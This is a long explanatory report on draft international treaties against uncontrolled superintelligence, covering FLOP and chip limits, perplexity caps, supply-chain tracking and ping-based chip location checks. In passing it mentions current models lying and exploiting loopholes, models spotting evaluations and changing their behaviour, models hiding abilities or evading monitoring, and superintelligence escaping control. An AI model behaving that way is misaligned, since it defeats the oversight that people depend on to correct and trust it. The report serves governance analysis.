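# Preventing Uncontrolled Superintelligence by Treaty and Compute Verification

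## What a treaty against uncontrolled superintelligence would have to do

Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. A superintelligence would be uncontrolled if no human institution could reliably direct, correct or stop it. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would bar states and companies from building such a system. The drafts differ in strictness, but under nearly all of them states would limit and monitor the specialised chips that large AI systems run on, and inspectors would check for cheating.

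### Why safety at home is not enough

The case for a treaty, rather than separate national laws, rests on the premise that "any actor building ASI, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If that is right, a government could make its own companies perfectly safe and still be at risk from a system built abroad. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state that acts alone may also weaken its AI industry while facing the same hazards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and the three coauthors work, calls this a coordination problem in its *Summary* of their text, because nobody gains from machines that go rogue but no state wants to fall behind its rivals.

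Rough estimates from Scher and colleagues in 2025 suggest that a country would gain little time by pausing alone. A pause by the United States might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China together, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. These estimates measure the gap between leading developers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it was unclear how far any of those developers were from superintelligence.

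The premise is that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape control, and that the rest of the world could not defend itself. Engineers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can read a goal from those numbers or write one into them. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. On defence, Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, cost far less than defending against them, and that attackers may have a head start even where defence eventually wins. This part of the argument is weaker, because it makes it likely that some attacks would succeed but falls well short of showing that one of them would endanger everybody.

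Many people outside MIRI also support a prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for one, and it has since gathered 71,390 signatures. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers (The Decoder, *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*), as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signatories need not accept the full premise, since the statement also cites unemployment and lost civil liberties.

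Skeptics object on different grounds. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Others say superintelligence is not coming soon and that nobody should sacrifice much to prevent it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, ranks this objection as the loudest and in some ways the best. Experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an account of a major scientific review. Scher and colleagues base their case for a treaty on a 10% chance of extinction, not on certainty. They answer the objection about timing by noting that no reliable method predicts when dangerous capabilities will appear. A reader who puts the chance of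 extinction at a small fraction of 1% has little reason to accept the treaty's burdens.

### A ban on all superintelligence, or only on uncontrolled systems

A treaty could forbid every superintelligence, or it could permanently forbid uncontrolled ones and permit any that humans can demonstrably control. Discussions of these treaties often conflate the two goals.

Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants a permanent ban on all smarter-than-human AI. Most drafts begin with a total ban but allow for lifting it later. The Future of Life Institute's statement would keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest are a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making an AI reliably do what people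 want), strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored development project.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed Plan A, a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China in which several companies would scale up slowly and reach superintelligence around 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one author describes an outright stop, Plan S, as a serious proposal that might even be better. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, stopping is preferable if the deal would be stable and building more capable AI early on would add little to safety. If the deal would probably collapse and the intermediate systems would help researchers, slow scaling is preferable, because a collapse would restart the race under worse conditions.

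For some writers, the two goals are nearly the same. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that superhuman general-purpose AI of the kind companies now pursue is uncontrollable by nature. If so, the permissive rule would not allow any of it to be built. He still leaves room for a later decision to build "genuinely controllable" general AI, if that proves possible.

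The goals differ most in what inspectors would have to establish. Under a total ban, they would have to establish whether a prohibited system exists. Building one with present methods takes thousands of chips, a facility to house them and a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can look for all of these without understanding the AI. Under the permissive rule, everyone already knows the system exists, and inspectors must establish how it will behave, including in situations nobody has tried.

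Mathematical proof would be the best evidence, but it has known limits, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. For architectures that can carry out any computation, whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property across all inputs is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer every time. These results concern the worst case, and the paper acknowledges that some restricted systems may be easy to check. Aguirre hopes engineers can build such systems, designing them from the start so that a chosen property, such as a human's ability to shut them down, has a formal proof. In 2025 this worked for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre expected AI proof software to extend it.

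Testing gives weaker evidence, especially for more capable systems. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit. Expert review can also be inconclusive, even when the developer cooperates. In May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published its review of a claim by the AI company Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development was very low. Although Anthropic had shared non-public material, METR judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR did not find that the risk was high. Treaty inspectors would be examining a far more capable system, perhaps one belonging to a rival government that wanted to protect its secrets.

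One inspection would not be enough. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous system exists, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive measures. A total ban would also be difficult to verify, because failing to find a hidden facility does not prove that none exists. But states have some experience looking for buildings and chips.

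### Training, inference and the units of compute

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on data, scores the output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is using the trained network to produce an answer.

Both use compute, the processing capacity that AI chips supply. The work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre estimates that, as of early 2025, training a leading model took about 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Everyone on Earth, each doing one calculation every five seconds without a break, would need around a billion years to do that many.

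FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. One H100, a chip Nvidia makes for AI data centres, performs about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and an H100-equivalent is any hardware of that speed. According to MIRI, this is three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A single H100 at full speed would need about 320 years for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days, or a little over three weeks at half their peak speed. Since a developer can reach the same total by using fewer chips for longer, limiting the size of a chip cluster is not the same as limiting total FLOP.

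Rules on training alone would not cover the capability a model can gain during inference by computing for longer before it answers. Aguirre estimates that o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, spent 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per question on puzzles that each take a competent person 10 to 100 seconds.

### Why the proposals control chips

AI progress draws on better algorithms as well as more compute, and training produces a file of weights. Algorithms and weights are information, so a published method or a stolen file can cross a border in moments at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. They are also expensive (sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025), and only a handful of firms can design and manufacture the most advanced ones. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to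 produce.

Most drafts try to act before training, also because weights are easy to copy. A state that shuts down a prohibited training run can prevent the weights from being created. If the run has already finished, the state can seize the data centre but may not know how many copies are stored elsewhere.

Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that limiting large training runs is imprecise, and that such runs may eventually be safe when accompanied by a strong enough argument. An adequate limit may also become too loose within a few years, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires.

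### From a compute cap to a full treaty text

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the first complete treaty texts. It sets two thresholds for training compute. Parties would prohibit all civilian and military systems above the upper threshold and regulate those between the two. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use. The verification provisions are limited. Parties would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate an agency to check them. That agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy such systems safely.

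*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and co-authors, then expanded the idea into a three-phase plan. First, national laws and institutions would prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Next, international bodies would keep that arrangement from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. Scientists would lay the foundations for transformative AI under human control only after those two phases.

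Aguirre's March 2025 essay is less centralised. It proposes hard caps on training compute and inference speed. States would enforce these through their own laws, with legal liability for developers and security functions inside the chips as a backstop. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but expects it to need even more political will because it routes all frontier development through one international body. That month, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and added a conditional treaty of its own, again built around a compute threshold.

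The most detailed text is the MIRI draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It developed from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fifteen articles include provisions on training limits, chip monitoring, research restrictions, disputes, the use of force and withdrawal, and its notes cite precedents from earlier arms control agreements. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the MIRI draft under the same title in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

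*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that four other international proposals all depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. The same concern applies to Aguirre's plan, although Aguirre maintains that existing chips can support a first version. It applies less to the MIRI draft, which would begin with on-site human inspectors and add automated controls as they mature.

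### Three tasks for any such regime

Underneath their differences, these proposals have to solve the same practical problem, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give it a usable shape. Their principle is that wherever enough computing capacity exists to violate the agreement, that capacity must be under control. Three tasks follow:

- **Keep new chips inside the regime.** Every new chip that could contribute to a violation must go from the factory to a monitored facility.
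- **Find existing chips.** Most would enter through the declarations that states make on joining. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to find the rest.
- **Stop the misuse of monitored chips.** No facility under inspection may carry out prohibited work.

The tasks depend on one another. The search for hidden chips can end after the treaty's early years only if no new chips leak out. If the preferred methods fail, governments can halt chip production at a few factories and cut the power to monitored data centres whose activity they cannot verify, but neither remedy works on a facility that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, yet the eight proposals they compared focus most on the misuse of monitored chips.

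## What the agreement would limit

Under the MIRI draft, states would limit both how much compute a developer may spend on training and how many chips anyone may keep out of the inspectors' view. Four numbers define the limits:

- Nobody may carry out a new training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- A developer needs approval for a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and inspectors monitor it. Smaller runs need neither.
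- Nobody may spend more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on post-training an older model. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant or teaches it to reason through problems.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a declared data centre, meaning one that its owner has reported and opened to inspection.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study. They set the threshold for prohibition low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and because they think setting it too high could do enormous damage.

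Some well-known models already exceed the draft's training limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using both, since the draft restricts new training and preserves access to current AI, but nobody could train a successor from scratch at the same scale. Without the post-training cap, a developer could get around this prohibition by continuing to train one of these models. The cap allows about 2% of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B.

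### Estimating the size of a training run

Engineers usually estimate training compute from two quantities: the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens in its training text. A token is a word or part of a word. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition each, or 2 FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. This gives the rule

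training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or almost exactly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is the draft's threshold for prohibition. A model a tenth as large, trained on a tenth as much text, takes 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the threshold for monitoring. A developer can also halve the parameters and double the text, which leaves the total unchanged and makes the model cheaper to run.

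The rule needs adjusting for other designs, such as the "mixture of experts" used in many recent models. These models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count. The rule covers a single pass of ordinary training, but leaves out abandoned runs, the compute used to generate artificial training data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed. A treaty would have to define which of these count as part of a run, or developers would move as much work as they could into whatever the definition omitted.

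### How the chip limit supports the training limit

At 8-bit precision, where each number takes up half the space and the arithmetic is coarser, an H100 runs at about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed. Chips spend part of any real run waiting for data or for one another, so 50% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. Sixteen H100s then deliver

16 × (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.

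At that rate, the largest cluster a group may keep without declaring it would have to run continuously for about 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and for about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> and break the main prohibition. By then, others would have trained models of the same size years earlier.

The chip limit supports the other two training limits much less. Training on the same sixteen chips would pass the monitoring threshold in just over a week and the post-training cap in 73 days. An owner could break either rule with hardware that inspectors have no right to see, so compliance at that scale would depend on national law, informants and intelligence work.

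Lowering the chip limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 1.6 would extend the time needed from a week to 73 days. Based on MIRI's estimate of the capacity of consumer PCs, it would also cover anyone with somewhere between five and sixteen of them in one place. The limit of 16, which is two standard servers of H100s, exempts hobbyists but covers many university departments and small companies.

### Exceptions, and who may change the numbers

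FLOP totals don't show what a model is for. A large model that steers cars may use as much compute as a general-purpose chatbot, so Scher and colleagues explicitly exempt safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. With these exemptions, the treaty would block fewer useful applications, but someone has to decide whether a given model is as narrow as its developer claims. A driving model trained partly on general text and video would be hard to classify.

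An Executive Council would have authority over the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI development could join later. Scher and colleagues keep the number of states needed for a change small so that the rules can keep up with the technology. States could revise the thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. The numbers might not appear in the treaty itself. Scher and colleagues compare them to the details of nuclear inspections, which each country settled with the International Atomic Energy Agency outside the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

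Quick revision matters because better algorithms will let a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP produce a more capable model each year. The same arrangement also lets two governments loosen the limits, and their companies would gain the most if they did.

### Four proposals, a thousandfold apart

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds from the four proposals that specify any. The proposals are the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's essay, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), in which Al Ramiah and colleagues design a "pause button" for AI development.

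| Proposal | Training run prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Processing speed prohibited above | Processing speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, about 100 H100s |
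| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s |

Only Scher and colleagues set a numerical limit on post-training. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable. This would cover small but effective changes that a numerical limit could miss, though someone must first establish that a change made the model more capable.

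A ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would stop developers from training new models on the scale of some existing ones. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that industry and financial markets would bear losses. A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would allow new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, but not most frontier models of early 2025, which Aguirre placed between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. With no lower tier of monitored runs, though, the treaty body would have less warning that a developer was approaching the limit.

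A prohibition starting at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would allow ten to a hundred times more training compute than those early-2025 models used. By the six-times rule, it would permit a dense model with about 2.2 trillion parameters and 76 trillion training tokens. Developers could continue much as before, under licence, and the cost to industry would be far lower. The public would rely on the licensing authority to notice danger at any scale below the prohibition.

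It is hard to establish how close developers have come to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP because companies publish too little for confident estimates of many models' compute, as Scher and colleagues note. Hardware gives some indication. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its 16-bit peak would do about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days and pass 10<sup>27</sup> in a little under eight months. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that every 10,000 H100-equivalents need roughly 10 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site could power about a million of them and, at the same utilization, pass 10<sup>27</sup> in a little over three weeks. Even the loosest of the four prohibitions would constrain a company with a site of that size.

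The speed thresholds also matter for training if they apply to training hardware. A cluster running at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, just within the unregulated range of *A Narrow Path*, would need more than three years to accumulate 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At Aguirre's threshold of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, it would need less than four months. Compliance under Aguirre's higher threshold therefore depends more on the honesty of developers below it.

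### How well FLOP tracks danger

One reason to limit FLOP is that an inspector who knows how many chips a developer has and how long they have been running can calculate an upper limit on the FLOP used in a training run. Another comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, limiting the FLOP used in that process limits the source of the intelligence.

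As algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP can produce much more capable models. A METR researcher, speaking personally, suggested that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from gains in compute efficiency, which a cap on raw compute would not limit. Post-training and longer inference also add capability for comparatively little compute.

A model's danger is even harder to estimate from a FLOP total. A state that wants to prevent loss of control cares whether a model can deceive its overseers, break into computers or do AI research by itself. No formula predicts these abilities from the amount of training compute. The draft's threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP therefore leaves a safety margin of unknown size, and a government that doubts the risk will see that margin as a sacrifice without a clear reason.

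### Limiting capability directly

An agreement could instead limit what models are able to do. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki suggested a version of this for AI companies, in which developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

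Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's proposal has two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and they argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They did not name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations. Their plan would permit superintelligence under conditions, so it resembles the permissive kind of treaty more than the halt in the MIRI draft.

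Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next, and averages the negative logarithm over all *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*, and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often quote the loss itself, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Lower is better for both measures, which are normally taken after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

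Small differences in log-perplexity can matter a great deal. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the last model gives the right token about 16% more probability on average than GPT-4 does. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but nobody has a theory that predicts which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear where on this scale.

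### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

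One of Kaplan's objections is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a tightening limit would have stopped it before the more capable o3. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, makes this comparison and also describes Kaplan's other two objections.

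Kaplan's second concern is that a company could worsen its score without weakening its model, for example by changing how it trains, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. The third is that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

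OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came from work done after pretraining. He still thinks perplexity is highly useful, and pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

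In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He compared reasoning models that anyone can download and that were built on base models of equal perplexity. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it carries over neatly, especially once a cap made post-training and longer inference the only ways to improve.

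The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, nevertheless supports a cap. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a cap would be good, but that other ways of slowing down would be better. As an example of gaming, they describe a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there. Auditors would spot that trick at once. The three researchers are more worried about subtler cases, such as a company that switches to a different training objective for reasons that may or may not be honest. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden.

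Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang. While a cap holds, researchers keep discovering better algorithms that nobody uses. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. A FLOP cap has the same weakness, which is one reason the MIRI draft also restricts research. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still smarter systems despite the cap. If they are right, a treaty that limited only pretraining, in FLOP or in perplexity, would fail, and the MIRI draft would depend heavily on its 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP limit on post-training, which sixteen undeclared chips can exceed in ten weeks.

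Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has begun to publish related figures about itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Such measures track what a treaty is meant to prevent more closely than a FLOP total does.

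Limits on capability are much harder for one government to check on another than limits on FLOP. Inspectors can calculate an upper bound on FLOP from the chips used and how long they ran. To measure perplexity, they need access to the model and a test text that its developer has not trained on. To measure evasion, they need a model that does not hide its abilities. They can get a final score only after the model is trained, although developers can forecast its loss in advance. A treaty body could still use capability tests to decide where to set its FLOP limit. If inspectors tested models trained legally just below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and found them more capable than expected, the Executive Council would have a reason to lower the limit before anyone trained the next ones.

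## Tracking chips and finding hidden data centres

A limit on training can be enforced only on chips that inspectors know about. New chips are easier to track because nearly all come from a few factories. Millions of older chips are already in buildings around the world, and nobody has a complete list of their owners.

### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, most often one of Nvidia's, which a factory, or fab, then prints onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of advanced logic chips, the part of an AI processor that does the arithmetic. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants can run the process used to make most of them. The fabs depend on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns.

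The logic chip also needs fast memory beside it, or it sits idle without enough data to process. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Packaging joins the memory and logic into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo then build and sell servers containing the packaged chips.

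Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track AI chips from the fabs that make their memory and logic through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transfer, until the chips were installed in a declared data centre. Some of the same production lines also make phone processors, but inspectors could distinguish AI chips by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication circuits. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

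The draft restricts chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Parties could normally sell chips to one another, with tracking, but a sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Non-parties would normally get neither. A chip is useful for a few years, whereas a fab could keep supplying a state long after that state had left the agreement. The Council could also cap yearly chip production to prevent states from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

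Tracking ends only when inspectors certify that a chip has been destroyed. Until then, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one, and its owner may not sell the parts without permission.

Even a small leak of chips would matter. According to *AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If one in a thousand went missing, that would be 800 chips, equivalent to 2,000 H100s. Someone who gathered them in one place could finish a prohibited run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

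### China's own supply chain

China has been building a second supply chain around Huawei, which designs its own AI chips, but it was still small in late 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures the Hudson Institute cites, puts Huawei's production at 1% to 2% of all American production.

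Memory is Huawei's main constraint. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* reports that CXMT, China's main memory company, has been closing the gap with the three foreign producers. However, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggests that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

The Chinese supply chain matters more to a treaty than it appears from these percentages, because the treaty sets its limits in absolute amounts. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. A B300 is faster than an H100, so even the low figure would fill six data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents, each able to break the main prohibition in little more than a day. Inspectors would need the same access to Chinese fabs as to TSMC's, and only the Chinese government could grant it.

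Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret fab for frontier chips today, because such fabs are too large and complex. Undercounting chips at a known fab seems the more immediate danger, because it would take fewer people and wouldn't require a new building that could be detected.

### Registers, transfers and the first 120 days

Each Party to the MIRI draft would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its territory and bring it into a declared facility. By the same deadline it would submit a register of these clusters, which it would then update at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network links between them. Anyone who wanted to move AI chips, even within one country, would have to give the agreement's technical body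 at least 14 days' notice and get its approval. Inspectors could watch the move.

Owners would keep their property. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where it was and add monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips from owners who prefer to sell and offer the rest cheap electricity.

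Inspectors could not reach every site at once, so an appendix to the draft has them start with the largest. The last column is based on the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | Time the smallest such cluster needs for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Above 1,000 | day 10 | 11.7 days |
| Above 100 | day 100 | 117 days |
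| Above 16 | year 2 | 2 years |

The smallest cluster in each group would come under monitoring just before it could finish a prohibited run. Larger clusters in the same group could finish one before monitoring began. A cluster with 9,000 H100-equivalents could do so in 31 hours, more than a week before its monitoring deadline.

The appendix also conflicts with the treaty text. The treaty gives states 120 days for all clusters, but the appendix leaves some until the second year, so a state could follow the appendix exactly and still breach the treaty. Negotiators would have to choose between a deadline that states would miss and a long period in which thousands of small clusters remained legal and uncounted.

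### Checking a chip's location with timed signals

Inspectors can count the chips in a room only while they are in it. Between visits, a chip could prove roughly where it was by answering a timed signal, or ping. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. For a round trip of *t* milliseconds,

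distance ≤ 300 km × *t* / 2.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. The true distance is usually much shorter, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and network equipment adds delay. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location further.

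Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A fast response is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may come from a congested network or from a chip in the wrong country. A missing response is also ambiguous, because the chip may be switched off. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. That hardly matters in Singapore, but Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond in under 0.9 milliseconds to show that it was still in Vietnam.

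Inspectors need to know which building a chip is in, and timing is too coarse to show that. Even a server installed in the data centre might take a tenth of a millisecond to get a chip's reply, so the chip could be up to 15 kilometres away. Inspectors would have to use cameras, seals and physical counts to confirm the building. Timing also locates the chip's cryptographic key rather than the chip, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined state. They expect tracking through firmware, the chip's built-in software, to work mainly against private owners, though those owners could decline the necessary update.

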